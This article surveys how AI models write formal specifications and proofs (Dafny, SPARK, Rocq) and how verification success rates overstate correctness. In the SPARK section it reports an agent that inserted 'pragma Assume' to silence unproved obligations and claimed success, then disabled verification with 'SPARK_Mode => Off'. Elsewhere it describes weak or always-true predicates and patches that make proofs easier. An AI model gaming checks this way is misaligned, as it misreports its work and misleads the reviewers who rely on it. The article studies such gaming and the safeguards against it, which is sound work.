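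The second version has that line, but its predicate is much weaker:

```
predicate IsMax(nums: seq<int>, r: int)
{
  r >= 0
}

method Max(nums: seq<int>) returns (r: int)
  ensures IsMax(nums, r)
{
  r := 0;
}
```

For `[5, 3, 7]` the method returns 0, which satisfies `r >= 0`, so Dafny accepts it again, and so does the script. To find the fault, someone has to run the predicate on a wrong answer or on certain right ones. Given `[5, 3, 7]` and 0, the predicate returns true when it should return false. It also rejects -2, the correct maximum of `[-4, -2]`.

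The third version goes back to the original predicate:

```
method Max(nums: seq<int>) returns (r: int)
  requires |nums| > 0
  ensures IsMax(nums, r)
{
  r := nums[0];
  var k := 1;
  while k < |nums|
    invariant 1 <= k <= |nums|
    invariant r in nums
    invariant forall i :: 0 <= i < k ==> nums[i] <= r
  {
    if nums[k] > r { r := nums[k]; }
    k := k + 1;
  }
}
```

Both halves of `IsMax` are necessary. Without `r in nums`, a method could return 1,000 for `[5, 3, 7]`, and without the comparison it could return 3.

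This contract is adequate for every non-empty list. An empty list has no maximum, so no code could satisfy the postcondition for it, and the `requires` line excludes it. But the request didn't mention empty lists, and the user may have wanted 0 or an error message. Dafny checks the `requires` line wherever other verified Dafny code calls the method, but ordinary Python code can still pass an empty list to the method's Python translation.

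### What Dafny had proved about the 99.1%

Vempaty and colleagues argue that a single "verified" rate mixes up three measures:

- Verifier acceptance is the share of samples that Dafny accepts.
- Reference to the specification is the share of accepted samples with an `ensures` line that names a predicate or function defined in the specification.
- Fidelity to the requirement is the extent to which the specification captures what the user asked for. Tests can only estimate it.

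Vempaty and colleagues measured the first two on a pipeline that Li, Zetzsche and Somayyajula published in 2025, in which a model writes a Dafny program, and Dafny verifies it and then translates it into Python. Vempaty and colleagues rebuilt the pipeline with Claude Opus 4.7 and ran it ten times on each of the 164 short programming problems in HumanEval, a widely used test of code generation. Dafny accepted 1,625 of the 1,640 samples (99.1%). Of the accepted samples, 94.7% had no postcondition, 3.4% had one that didn't refer to anything in the specification, and 1.9% had one that did. On two other problem sets, Dafny accepted 97.2% and 92.2% of the samples, but only 2.7% and 2.3% of the accepted samples had a postcondition that referred to the specification.

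The prompt probably explains most of this. The example it gives the model to imitate is a method with no postcondition, followed by test cases written as `expect` statements. Dafny assumes these statements are true during verification, and the program checks them only when it runs. A model that imitates the example therefore gives Dafny almost nothing to prove.

Dafny's acceptance was also weak evidence that a sample was correct. According to the published counts, 1,270 of the 1,640 samples passed an extended set of tests for the same problems, and 370 failed. Dafny had rejected only 15 samples, so at least 355 of the samples it accepted (22%) failed the tests.

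Vempaty and colleagues blame the measure rather than the pipeline for the misleading number, because the pipeline never aimed to prove that programs do what they should. They also note that their second measure checks only the form of a contract. It would reject the third version of `Max` if the model had written the two conditions directly into the `ensures` line instead of naming `IsMax`, and it would accept a predicate defined as `true`. The 94.7% is firmer than the 1.9% because it doesn't depend on where a model puts its definitions.

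Their own pipeline, VCG, rejects any component that doesn't refer to the specification. In an internal audit before they added this rule, about 27% of the components Dafny had accepted would have failed it. VCG divides the work among seven agents, with separate ones for the specification, the code and the proof, and has Dafny translate the result into Rust. On one set of Rust problems, it produced 1,080 fully verified samples, of which 124 (11.48%) failed hidden tests. On the problems that *VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) took from the exercise site LeetCode, 229 of 1,545 verified samples (14.82%) failed.

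A program can fail the hidden tests because its specification misses part of the requirement, because it runs too slowly, or because of an error in the translation to Rust or a fault in the test software. The published totals don't separate these causes. Passing the hidden tests doesn't show that the specification is good either. Of the 1,316 LeetCode samples that passed, only 535 (41%) also passed VeriContest's stricter checks of the specification.

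### Running a postcondition on wrong answers

VeriContest contains 1,006 competitive-programming problems, each with an English description, a specification for the Rust verifier Verus, a program and a proof. Its tool Post2Exe translates a postcondition into a program that can be run on an input and a proposed output. Xie and colleagues supply correct outputs from the verified solution and a median of 2,610 wrong outputs per problem, which they produce by deliberately introducing bugs into the solution and by altering correct outputs directly. A postcondition is too weak if it accepts a wrong output and too strict if it rejects a correct one.

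Xie and colleagues also ran Post2Exe on the benchmark's own specifications. It could translate 85% of the postconditions, and people reviewed the rest. In this way they found 60 postconditions that were too weak, although experts had already reviewed the specifications by hand. One was for a program that must find the first and last position of a number in a sorted list and return -1 for both if the number is absent. The postcondition didn't rule out positions below -1, so it accepted the answer `[-9, -8]`.

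If a specification accepts even one output that really is wrong, the specification is flawed. Passing every test is some evidence that a specification is correct but not proof, as with programs, because a postcondition may be wrong only for lists longer than any in the tests.

Post2Exe also checks only the postcondition, not the precondition. In *Beyond Type-checking*, Nair, Liu and colleagues (2026) constructed by hand a specification that scored perfectly on right and wrong outputs, even though its precondition excluded every input the program was supposed to handle. In the maximum example, a model could keep the full `IsMax` and write `requires |nums| == 1`. Returning the only element would then satisfy the contract. Nair and colleagues did not measure how often models write such preconditions.

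Checking a precondition requires something to compare it with. Xie and colleagues use the benchmark's own precondition and ask a model to prove that each implies the other. Verus checks the proofs, and people compare the preconditions when no proof succeeds.

Ye, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *VERINA*, a benchmark of 189 programming tasks in Lean, extend this comparison to postconditions. Let P and Q be the reference precondition and postcondition, and P′ and Q′ the model's. The model's specification matches the reference if

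- P(x) and P′(x) are true for the same inputs x, and
- for every x that satisfies P, Q(x, y) and Q′(x, y) are true for the same outputs y.

Their evaluator first looks for a proof of each implication, and if it finds none, it runs test cases. One task is to remove the element at position k from a list, counting from 0, so the reference precondition is that k is less than the length. If a model writes "less than the length minus 1", a list of five elements with k = 4 shows that its precondition is too strict. If it writes "less than the length plus 1", k = 5 shows that it is too loose. When all the tests pass but there is no proof, the evaluator reports only that the implication might hold. (Ye and colleagues call a specification "sound" if it admits only correct programs. Xie and colleagues call the same property "complete", so rates published under these names can't be compared directly.)

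A specification can fail an evaluation because of problems with the evaluation itself. *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested specifications for HumanEval in Rocq by requiring a model to prove that the specification accepts each right output. The best model's specifications scored 28.05%. On specifications written by experts, the best prover could complete the proofs for all the right outputs in only 50 of 164 cases (30%), so the score was limited largely by the ability to find proofs. Nair and colleagues had a similar problem with a test-based evaluation, in which 357 of 469 recorded failures came with errors in the evaluation software.

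### Looking for a second program that fits

The checks so far all need test cases or a reference specification. DafnyCert, a tool by Silva, Amaral and colleagues (2026), needs neither, because it checks only whether a contract allows different outputs for the same input. Silva and colleagues call a contract strong if it allows exactly one output for every permitted input, and weak if it allows more than one for some input.

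To show that a contract is strong, DafnyCert writes a new method that calls the original twice with the same input, and claims that the two results are equal. Like KeY, Dafny relies only on the contract of a called method, so it must prove, for all x, y and y′:

P(x) and Q(x, y) and Q(x, y′) together imply y = y′.

Under the third version of `Max`, y and y′ both occur in the list, and both are at least as large as every element in it. Each is therefore at least as large as the other, so they are equal.

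DafnyCert shows that a contract is weak by altering the code until it finds a second program that Dafny also accepts and an input on which the two programs return different results. One method in the study calculates how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is too high. The benchmark that supplied it labelled its contract strong, but the only postcondition was `result >= 0`. When DafnyCert replaced the whole body with `result := 0`, Dafny still accepted the method. For a ladder with a single rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1, the original returns 462 and the replacement returns 0.

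Both kinds of evidence are certificates, and the trusted base is Dafny and a validator that checks that the original method and its contract are unchanged. Silva and colleagues obtained certificates for 3,910 methods, 91% of them automatically, and compared the results with the labels in two existing benchmarks. In one, the labels were based on how a language model had produced the specifications. Among its files with a single method, 252 of the 359 contracts labelled strong (70.2%) were weak. People had labelled the other benchmark, and the certificates contradicted 20 of its 218 labels. In 19 of those cases, the person had labelled a weak contract strong.

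A strong contract can still be wrong. If the request is for the maximum of a list and the model defines `IsMax` as the minimum, the contract allows exactly one output for every list, and DafnyCert certifies it as strong. When a request has more than one correct answer, a faithful contract is weak because it allows all of them. For example, if the request is for the position of a maximum, the contract must allow the position of either 7 in `[7, 3, 7]`.

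For five contracts that a model might write for the maximum, the checks would give these results:

| Contract and code | Dafny | Reference to the specification | Right and wrong outputs | DafnyCert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No postcondition, returns 0 | accepts | fails | fails | weak |
| `IsMax` means `r >= 0`, returns 0 | accepts | passes | fails | weak |
| Correct conditions written into the `ensures` line | accepts | fails | passes | strong |
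| Correct `IsMax`, but only one-element lists allowed | accepts | passes | passes | strong |
| `IsMax` describes the minimum | accepts | passes | fails | strong |

Only the third contract is adequate, but it fails a check in the table. The fourth passes every check, and only a test of the precondition would show that it is inadequate.

### Why the request stays out of reach

Each of these tools compares a formal text with something equally precise, such as test cases, a reference specification or another program. The request is in English, so a person or model has to translate it before the tool can compare anything, and that translator can misunderstand it too.

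Nair and colleagues found an example in CLEVER, another benchmark with reference specifications. The task is to return the area of a triangle with base a and height h. The reference specification amounts to this:

if a = 0, then (result = 0, and if a ≠ 0, then 2 × result / a = h).

The second condition belongs outside the brackets. As written, the reference specification requires nothing when a is not 0, so it accepts 999 as the area of a triangle with base 2 and height 3. The model's specification correctly required a × h / 2 for non-negative sides. An evaluation that uses the reference as ground truth would mark the model's better specification as wrong.

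VERINA had a faulty reference too, although at least two of its authors had reviewed every task. Ganguly, Singh and colleagues (2026) found the fault when *Eureka*, their public service for completing Lean proofs, disproved the statement it was supposed to prove, which lacked a necessary precondition. Proof attempts can expose a specification that is too strong for the code to satisfy, but they don't expose one that is too weak, because a weaker specification is easier to prove.

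A second translation of the same request might serve as a check on the first. Maji (2026), in *When Verification Is Not Agreement*, tried this with the numerical eligibility rules for clinical trials. One model turned the rules into a Dafny predicate, another wrote a method to decide eligibility, and Dafny checked whether the two agreed. When both models worked from the same list of extracted facts, verification succeeded for 50 of 52 documents, but the shared list gave them no opportunity to interpret the rules differently. When each worked from the original text, agreement fell to 59.3% of 91 documents, even with GPT-4.1-mini in both roles.

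That figure probably exaggerates how inconsistent the model is. One prompt was for the literal wording and the other for the clinical intent, so some disagreement was likely. Disagreements are still useful because they point to passages that a person should read. Agreement is weaker evidence, since both readings can contain the same mistake. In a run with a weaker second model, one apparent agreement arose because that model called the first model's predicate instead of working out the rules itself.

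A specification can omit some of a problem's requirements. Breen and colleagues translated competition problems into Dafny and had a model write verified solutions. They ran 127 of these solutions, all for easy or medium problems, on the original tests. Of these, 38 passed and 89 ran out of time or memory; none failed because of a wrong answer. The original problems limited time and memory, but the Dafny specifications generally did not, so a slow program could satisfy them. Dafny's translation into Python also caused part of the slowness.

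Only the person who made the request can say whether the specification captures it, but that person may not need to read Dafny. For instance, the certificate for the ladder method can be restated as a question any user could answer, which is whether the program may return 0 for a ladder whose only rung is 463 units up.

### Success rates with and without a given specification

Xie and colleagues gave ten models a single attempt at each VeriContest task. The best, GPT-5.5, wrote working code for 97.51% of the problems and an acceptable specification for 57.16%. Given the correct specification and code, it found a proof for 13.82%. When it had to write the specification, code and proof from the English description, it succeeded on 6.76%. Proofs looked like the main obstacle. On a subset of 200 problems, ten rounds of repair using error messages raised GPT-5.5's proof rate to 48.5%.

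Newer models have largely removed that obstacle. In *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (October 2026), Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues translated the programs and specifications of 1,007 VeriContest problems into Lean. Claude Opus 5.5 proved all 1,325 resulting theorems, at a median cost of $1.20 each. In Verus, with up to ten attempts per problem, it solved 49 of the 50 problems with the longest published proofs. It may have seen some of those Verus proofs in training, but nobody had written Lean proofs of the 1,325 theorems before.

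Models have also improved at writing code and proof together from a given specification. Breen and colleagues reported 56.4% on their competition problems in June 2026. Because the specification was fixed, a script could guard against changed contracts and skipped proofs, as in the Iris work. A second model looked for predicates rewritten to be always true. In August, *P³* (2026), a study of planning the program and its proof together, reported 74.6% on VERINA with Claude Opus 4.7. In November, Ganguly and colleagues used DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, an open-weight model, to solve all 77 tasks in AlgoVeri, a benchmark of classical algorithms.

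| Source | The model receives | The model writes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | description | specification | 57.16% |
| Xie and colleagues | description | specification, code and proof | 6.76% |
| Vempaty and colleagues | description | specification, code and proof | 7.79% (LeetCode problems only) |
| Breen and colleagues | description and specification | code and proof | 56.4% |
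| *P³* | specification | code and proof | 74.6% |
| Ganguly and colleagues | specification | code and proof | 100% |
| Serbanuta and colleagues | description, specification and code | proof | 100% |

The problems, models and numbers of attempts differ from row to row, so the table can't be used to rank the systems. The two lowest rates are for writing everything from a description, and both come from models older than Opus 5.5. Even if every proof now succeeded, GPT-5.5 would solve only about 56% of VeriContest, given its rates for specifications and code and assuming that its mistakes in the two are independent. Newer models may well write better specifications, but the experiments with the perfect scores didn't test this, because they supplied the specification. Serbanuta and colleagues verify code for customers, which requires writing specifications from scratch, and they don't yet know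 how well their results will carry over to that work.

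## Security software written by AI agents and proved in Ada/SPARK

The request for a maximum left open what to do with an empty list. Cryptographic software has published standards that settle most such questions in advance and often include sample inputs and outputs. But the standards are in English, so someone still has to turn them into contracts. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes a project in which AI agents wrote the contracts, the code and the proof annotations.

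Philipp, who works at the German security company secunet, published the study in July 2026. The agents wrote in SPARK, a subset of the programming language Ada suited to formal analysis. SPARK's verifier, GNATprove, checked whether the agents' proofs succeeded. Like Frama-C, it relies on proof obligations and solvers.

### 49,280 obligations

The software includes encryption and signature algorithms, some designed to resist quantum computers ("post-quantum"). It also includes the protocols that VPNs (IKEv2), secure websites (TLS 1.3) and remote logins (SSH) use to set up connections. Many of the parts work together in a chat client that runs without an ordinary operating system.

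| Part | What GNATprove proved | Lines of code | Obligations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic library | correct results for hash functions, AES and X25519; no run-time errors in the rest | 33,100 | 34,820 |
| Certificate authority | correct parsing; no run-time errors in the rest | 17,300 | 2,696 |
| TLS 1.3 and chat client | no run-time errors | 15,000 | 3,496 |
| IKEv2 | no run-time errors | 6,700 | 2,039 |
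| SSH | no run-time errors | 3,800 | 1,190 |
| Hash map | correct results | 1,800 | 5,039 |
| Total | | 77,700 | 49,280 |

Run-time errors include overflow, reading past the end of an array and using a variable before it has a value. The language defines these errors, so an agent can't weaken a proof of their absence by writing a poor postcondition. But their absence is a modest claim, much like what Dafny proves about a method without a postcondition. It is essentially all that GNATprove proved for the post-quantum algorithms and the protocols.

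The agents also wrote mathematical models of the hash functions, the AES cipher and X25519, a method for agreeing on a secret key. GNATprove then proved that the code computes what the models specify. Such proofs take far more proof obligations per line. The hash map, a lookup structure whose code and contracts a person wrote, has 2.8, compared with 0.3 for the SSH code.

### From a counterexample to an accepted proof

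An agent begins by writing tests from the standard. It then writes the types and contracts, followed by the code with its loop invariants. Once the code compiles, the agent runs the tests and GNATprove. This invented function is small enough to follow through the loop:

```
subtype Index is Integer range 0 .. 255;

function Next (I : Index) return Index is
begin
   return I + 1;
end Next;
```

The function returns the position after `I` in a table with 256 entries. Its return type allows only numbers from 0 to 255, so GNATprove must prove that `I + 1` is in that range whenever `I` is. It can't, so it reports that the range check might fail, for example when `I = 255`. The agent then has to work out what kind of failure this is. Philipp's instructions list five kinds: a real bug, a missing contract, a weak loop invariant, a missing statement of what the code leaves unchanged, and a limitation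 of the prover.

Several revisions would make GNATprove accept the function. Changing the return statement to `return (I + 1) mod 256;` makes the position wrap to 0 after 255. Adding the precondition `I < 255` leaves the function body unchanged, but GNATprove must then prove that no caller passes 255. The right choice between them depends on what the table is for. The agent could also insert `pragma Assume (I < 255);`, the SPARK counterpart of VeriFast's `assume`, but the function would still fail at 255.

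In the first version of an ML-KEM implementation, a post-quantum method for agreeing on a key, an agent used `pragma Assume` to silence obligations it could not prove, then reported success. Philipp caught this in review and added a rule against it to the agent's instructions. The agent then used the setting `SPARK_Mode => Off` to exclude code from verification in many places.

Philipp did not set up an automatic ban on that setting, because some code, such as network socket handling, has to be outside SPARK. The project relied on the instructions and human review instead. Enforcement can be stricter where no code needs an exemption. The forum post *SPARK is now in the vericoding benchmark* describes a test program, used for 26 small tasks, that rejects both tricks and any run in which GNATprove checked nothing. In a larger project, a script could compare the exemptions with a list approved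 by a person.

When an obligation fails for a reason other than a bug, the agent first tries easy changes, such as tighter types and stronger invariants, and only then gives the solvers more time. The solvers still could not prove two obligations, one about byte positions in ML-KEM and one about rearranging bits in AES, so the agent proved both in the proof assistant Isabelle.

Philipp started the instructions from a report that an AI research tool had written about SPARK, and the agents added what they learned after each project. Such instructions can help a lot. In the forum post's experiment, a small model solved none of the 26 tasks in five attempts each, even with GNATprove's error messages, because it kept leaving an array uninitialised. When given a short description of the usual way to write such code, it solved 19 of them in one attempt each, though some of the tasks closely resembled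 those used to develop the description. Philipp switched from GPT-5.5 to Claude Opus 4.8 partway through, mainly to save money, and noticed no change in quality.

### Four layers of checks

Philipp ranks proof as the strongest of four layers because it covers every input. It rules out run-time errors in all the code that GNATprove analyses, and wrong results where the code has a correct model. But it missed a mistake in the agent's code for FrodoKEM, another post-quantum method, which encodes a message in a grid of numbers. The draft specification, *FrodoKEM* (Longa, Bos and colleagues, 2026), requires each number to carry B bits of the message, where B depends on the parameter set. The agent's code always used two bits. An 8-by-8 grid carries a 192-bit message at three bits per number, but only 128 bits at two. The mistake caused no run-time error, so all the proof obligations held.

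The second layer, known-answer tests, revealed the mistake. These tests run the code on published inputs and compare every byte of the result with the published output. Only the tests for the larger parameter sets failed, because two bits per number is correct for the smallest set.

These tests can miss an error that occurs on very few inputs. *A blueprint for formal verification of Apple corecrypto* (2026) describes an early version of Apple's code for ML-DSA, a post-quantum signature algorithm. The code lacked a step, so in rare cases a number left its expected range and the result was wrong. Apple found the error through a proof and warns that existing test suites might never have revealed it. Philipp's agents also implemented ML-DSA, but there is no proof that their code computes the right result. GNATprove could still have caught an error like Apple's if the agent had declared the number's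 range. If the number were wrong but within its range, only the tests could catch it.

The third layer connects the software to independent programs, and it found a mistake in the SSH code. Ylonen and Lonvick (2006), in *The Secure Shell (SSH) Transport Layer Protocol*, define each encryption key as

HASH(K || H || X || session_id),

where || joins data end to end, K is the secret the two sides have agreed on, H is a hash of the exchange so far, and X is a letter that stands for the key's purpose. The agent's code had X before H. GNATprove proved every obligation, since no contract stated the order. The opening handshake with the widely used program OpenSSH also appeared to work, because that stage uses H but none of the derived keys. The first encrypted packet then decrypted to the wrong data. Two copies of the agent's own program would have derived the same wrong keys and understood each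 other perfectly.

A connection test with an honest partner doesn't show how the software handles an attacker. In *Verification Theatre*, Kobeissi (2026) reports thirteen vulnerabilities in two cryptographic libraries that have formal proofs, including a missing validation step that X25519 requires. An honest partner sends valid data, so connections would work without that step. Nine of the thirteen were in code outside the proofs, and the other four were in the specifications or proofs. Philipp's software has unproved code too, including its source of random numbers. GNATprove assumes that this code satisfies its contract but doesn't check it.

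The fourth layer tests whether running time depends on secrets. If it does, an attacker may be able to work out a key by measuring it. GNATprove doesn't reason about time, so Philipp built a pass/fail check from two other tools, TIMECOP and dudect. According to the security research group CRoCS, TIMECOP marks secrets as uninitialised memory and runs the program under the memory checker Valgrind, which warns if a branch or a memory address depends on a secret. Dudect, which Reparaz, Balasch and Verbauwhede present in *Dude, Is My Code Constant Time?*, times the code on two classes of secret input and tests statistically whether the times differ. Philipp gives no example of a leak that either tool caught.

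Valgrind's standard version does not report divisions that use a secret, although division instructions take longer for some numbers than for others. In *KyberSlash*, Bernstein, Bhargavan and colleagues (2025) used such divisions to recover keys from the official reference code for Kyber, which became ML-KEM. One attack took about four minutes and succeeded in all ten trials. The code had seemed safe because compilers usually turn division by a constant into multiplication, but the compiler produced division instructions when run with a common option that makes programs smaller. Bernstein and colleagues wrote a patch that makes Valgrind report these divisions, but the patched version still checks only the compiled program it is run on and the paths taken in that run.

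This property can also be stated formally. Bernstein and colleagues labelled each value in another implementation as secret or public, and a type checker then rejected any division, branch or memory address that used a secret. It found one of the two leaks immediately but missed the other because the researchers had wrongly labelled some data as public.

### Properties with no formal statement

Many of the properties that Philipp could only test can be stated formally, but nobody in the project had done so. Others have no formal statement.

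| Property of the new code | Formal statement | Check in Philipp's project |
|---|---|---|
| No run-time errors | supplied by the language | proof |
| AES gives the right result | a mathematical model | proof and known-answer tests |
| ML-DSA gives the right result | possible, but not written | known-answer tests |
| ML-KEM's running time is independent of secrets | possible, but not written | TIMECOP and dudect |
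| TLS keeps messages secret from an attacker | possible, but not written | none |
| The SSH code works with OpenSSH | none | connection tests |
| The code is easy to read | none | human review |
| The default settings are sensible | only once someone has chosen them | human review |

Philipp found the code reviewable but not always clean. The agent had copied the FrodoKEM code for each parameter set instead of writing it once in a general form, and some comments didn't match the code. Neither problem affects the proofs, but a programmer who later fixes one copy may overlook the others.

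SSH shows why default settings are difficult to check. In the SSH standard, Ylonen and Lonvick say that a client should confirm that a server's key belongs to that server. They also allow the client to accept the key unchecked, but warn that this leaves the connection open to active attacks. A client that accepted every key by default would therefore connect to OpenSSH without trouble and pass a proof of full conformance to the standard. A rule that the client must refuse unknown keys is easy to state formally, but a person has to decide to require it.

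### Proving a decoder that already existed

Philipp's agents wrote new programs. *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (Shlyakhtun, Gryzlov and colleagues, August 2026) describes agents that wrote proofs about existing C code in liblzma, a widely used compression library. Proofs about the decoder would not have stopped the backdoor that made liblzma notorious in 2024, because that attack used the build and release process.

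The main result is a theorem for each of 22 functions involved in decompressing data. Given the function's precondition and the contracts of the functions it calls, each theorem guarantees that the function makes no invalid memory access and that, if it returns, the result matches a model. The proof assistant Rocq checked all the proofs.

People wrote and reviewed the models and contracts, and the agents wrote the proofs. Each agent could edit only its assigned proof file and could not change a definition or the statement of a theorem. An agent that judged a statement unprovable had to stop, explain why and suggest a correction for a person to approve.

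In one case, an agent was working on the code that reads a stream in chunks, some compressed and some to be copied unchanged. The loop invariant allowed a state in which the program had set the output size for a compressed chunk but would next copy a chunk unchanged. The proof could not continue unless the invariant ruled this out. The agent explained why the C program could never reach that state and proposed an extra condition. The person responsible for the specification checked the argument and approved the condition, and agents then proved it at nine places in the code. Philipp's ML-KEM agent also had proof obligations it couldn't prove, but it was able to assume they were true. In the liblzma project, a Rocq command listed every assumption behind each finished theorem, so any new assumption would have appeared in the list.

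The largest proof was for `lzma_decode`, a 338-line C function. It took 1,595 agent sessions over 70 days and runs to 183,268 lines, or about 540 for each line of C. Much of the length comes from the function's macros, which are abbreviations that the compiler replaces with longer code. Expanding them brings the function to 1,934 lines. The agents also repeated themselves, and about 42% of the lines in the 28 files that make up most of the proof belong to blocks that occur word for word in more than one part of it. Rocq could take hours to check a single file.

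The researchers ran the real decoder in a debugger, recorded its state before and after each call, and compared the results with the model. This led to six corrections before the agents began the corresponding proofs. Unlike Philipp's known-answer tests, which checked new code against a standard, these tests checked a new specification against old code. They can therefore show that the model matches the decoder's behavior, but not that this behavior is correct.

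The theorems also don't apply directly to the liblzma that people use. The verification tool could not handle some C constructs in `lzma_decode`, so the researchers rewrote the function's control flow. Someone would still have to show that the two versions behave the same way. The researchers also found null-pointer operations that the C standard leaves undefined. These can occur when a program calls the decoder with no input, but the precondition of `lzma_decode` excludes that call, so the theorem does not cover it.

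### What people still had to do

Philipp chose the overall design and the checks, reviewed the agents' work, and wrote none of their code, contracts or proof steps. He spent about 16 hours on ML-KEM, FrodoKEM and SSH together, and the models cost €150. A junior SPARK developer had needed six weeks, about 240 hours, to write a comparable version of FrodoKEM and prove that it has no run-time errors, while the agent's version took about six hours of supervision. That is a 40-fold saving in time, or about 20-fold when Philipp includes reviewing and building the instructions. He describes this single comparison as only illustrative.

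The low number of hours also raises the question of how closely Philipp reviewed the code. If all twelve agent-written modules took as long on average as these three, Philipp spent about 64 hours on 76,000 lines, or nearly 1,200 lines an hour, which is too fast for anyone to read code closely. Philipp's main task was to compare the specifications with the standards, which takes less reading, but the agents had also written those specifications and many of the tests. Philipp did not audit the tests separately, and warns that an agent can build the same wrong assumption into both code and test.

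Shlyakhtun and colleagues left more of the work to people. Their function contracts come to 5,314 lines, and the models and some supporting proofs to another 3,684. This is a lot to write and review, but far less than the roughly 257,000 lines of other proofs and supporting code. They report no working hours and no comparison with a human-only project, so the labour saved is unknown. The six corrections to the models also show that specifications need testing even when people write them.

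## AI-written proofs about the machine code of existing software

The liblzma researchers wrote more than 5,000 lines of contracts for their agents to prove. In autumn 2026, two teams found ways to get a specification with less work. A team from Anthropic and the formal-verification startup Theorem converted existing tests into a specification. Google DeepMind had one AI agent draft the specification under human guidance and other agents prove that the code met it. Both teams proved their theorems about machine code, the instructions that a processor executes, instead of source code in a language like C.

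### From a fuzz test to a theorem

Fuzzing tests software by running it on huge numbers of random inputs and watching for crashes. To fuzz a library, a developer writes a short function, called a fuzz test or fuzz harness, that receives bytes and passes them to the library. Google's OSS-Fuzz service runs these tests for many open-source projects, so many already exist.

On 22 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The work took a few weeks and covered 239 fuzz tests, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The method, as Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Pre-QED*, goes like this:

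1. A compiler turns the library and its fuzz test into a single program for RISC-V, an open processor design. It also inserts checks called sanitizers, which stop the program if it misuses memory or does something that the C standard leaves undefined.
2. Software combines this program with formal models of the RISC-V processor and of Linux, and generates the theorem that the program never crashes.
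3. Claude writes a proof in Rocq, and Rocq's core checks it.
4. If Claude finds a real bug, it patches the library. The software then generates a new theorem about the patched program, and Claude has to prove that one.

The sanitizers make the theorem much stronger. A program that reads one byte past the end of an array usually doesn't crash but carries on with the wrong data. With the sanitizers, the same read stops the program, so a proof that the program never crashes also shows that it never makes such a read.

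The theorem covers every input smaller than 64 MB. For each one, the program must end normally, without a memory error or a failed assertion, whatever the modelled operating system returns and wherever it places the program's data. The number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits, so fuzzing can test only a sample of them. The 64 MB limit is a setting, and raising it requires generating and proving the theorem again.

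Some fuzz tests check for more than crashes. A test for a compression library may compress the input, decompress the result and stop with an error if the output differs from the original input. For such a test, the theorem also guarantees that decompression recovers the original input.

Nobody had to write a specification by hand, and the libraries' developers, not Claude, wrote the fuzz tests. The trusted base is the fuzz test, the theorem statement, the models of RISC-V and Linux, the Rocq checker, and the computer the checker runs on.

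OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the proofs total about 180 million lines of Rocq. In its example, a program with 18,000 instructions has a proof of about 600,000 lines. That is about 33 lines per instruction, but people don't need to read any of them.

### Why the theorem is about compiled code

The KyberSlash code leaked keys only when the compiler ran with certain options, so reading the C source could not show whether it was safe. A proof about machine code applies directly to the compiler's output, so it holds even if the compiler has a bug. Keles (2026) points out in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that one model of the processor also replaces a separate model of each language, since all languages compile to the same instructions.

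However, the theorem covers only one compiled program. Most phones, PCs and servers have Arm or x86 processors, so their copies of the library consist of different instructions, normally without the sanitizers' checks. A memory error in the C source would usually affect every compiled version, so the proof is good evidence about the source, but it does not cover the copy on an ordinary laptop.

### What a stuck proof may mean

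Claude may fail to prove a theorem because the library has a bug, or only because Claude missed a necessary invariant. The fuzz test may also misuse the library, for example by reading from a stream it has already closed, which can crash the program even though the library is not at fault. Or the model of Linux may allow a response that the real system never gives. Running the program on a suspect input shows whether the crash is real, but someone may still have to decide whether the test or the library is at fault.

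Lim and colleagues report that the project uncovered hundreds of bugs. Some appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which fuzzing is unlikely to reach. One bug was in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. According to OpenNET, certain inputs made the library write past the end of a buffer, and the flaw is now listed in the public vulnerability database (CVE-2026-56132). Claude also found logic errors.

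The fourth step gives the agent some influence over what it has to prove, because editing the library changes the theorem, even though the agent can't edit the theorem directly. For example, a patch that made a parser reject every file would make the parser easy to prove crash-free. To discourage this, the pipeline penalises patches and gives the agent extra credit for proving which inputs a patch affects. It also logs every patch for an audit. These safeguards are weaker than the rule for VeriFast annotations, where a script can reject any change to the code, but such a rule would have left no way to continue after finding a bug.

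For a patched library, the theorem holds only for the patched version, so users benefit only after they install the fix. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic is publishing the proofs for tests that needed no code changes and the specifications of tests that Claude could not prove. Lim and colleagues counted public proofs for 32 of the 123 libraries, about a quarter.

### Reading twice from the same stream

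Lim and colleagues, who work on fuzzing at the National University of Singapore, think fuzz tests make poor specifications. A fuzz test usually makes one fixed series of calls, so a proof about it covers only programs that use the library in the same way. They illustrate this with an invented library that reads data from a stream in chunks. This is a simplified version with other names:

```
int read_chunk(stream *s, char *buf, int len)
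{
  if (s->pos >= s->size) return 0;
  if (len > s->size) len = s->size;
  memcpy(buf, s->data + s->pos, len);
  s->pos = s->pos + len;
  return len;
}

void fuzz_test(char *input, int n)
{
  char buf[64];
  stream *s = open_stream(input, n);
  if (s != 0) {
    read_chunk(s, buf, 64);
    close_stream(s);
  }
}
```

The field `pos` records how much of the stream the program has already read, and `memcpy` copies the next `len` bytes into `buf`. The second `if` is supposed to prevent reading past the end, but it compares `len` with the size of the whole stream instead of the number of bytes left, `s->size - s->pos`.

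The fuzz test opens a stream, reads once and closes it. On the first read `pos` is 0, so the whole stream is left and the faulty comparison gives the right answer. The test program therefore never crashes on any input, and Claude could prove this. But if another program reads 40 bytes twice from a 64-byte stream, the second call compares 40 with 64 instead of with the 24 bytes left, so the function copies 40 bytes and reads 16 bytes past the end.

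Lim and colleagues measured how much the real fuzz tests leave out. For 29 of the 32 libraries with public proofs, they counted how many of the library's public functions the fuzz test calls. They then had AI agents write broader tests, which they call verification harnesses, and counted again.

| Library | Original fuzz test | Verification harness |
|---|---|---|
| cJSON | 6.5% | 100% |
| libpcap | 9.4% | 88.7% |
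| zstd | 30.3% | 90.4% |
| bzip2 | 33.3% | 100% |
| zlib | 58.0% | 93.2% |
| Average of all 29 | 22.1% | 89.3% |

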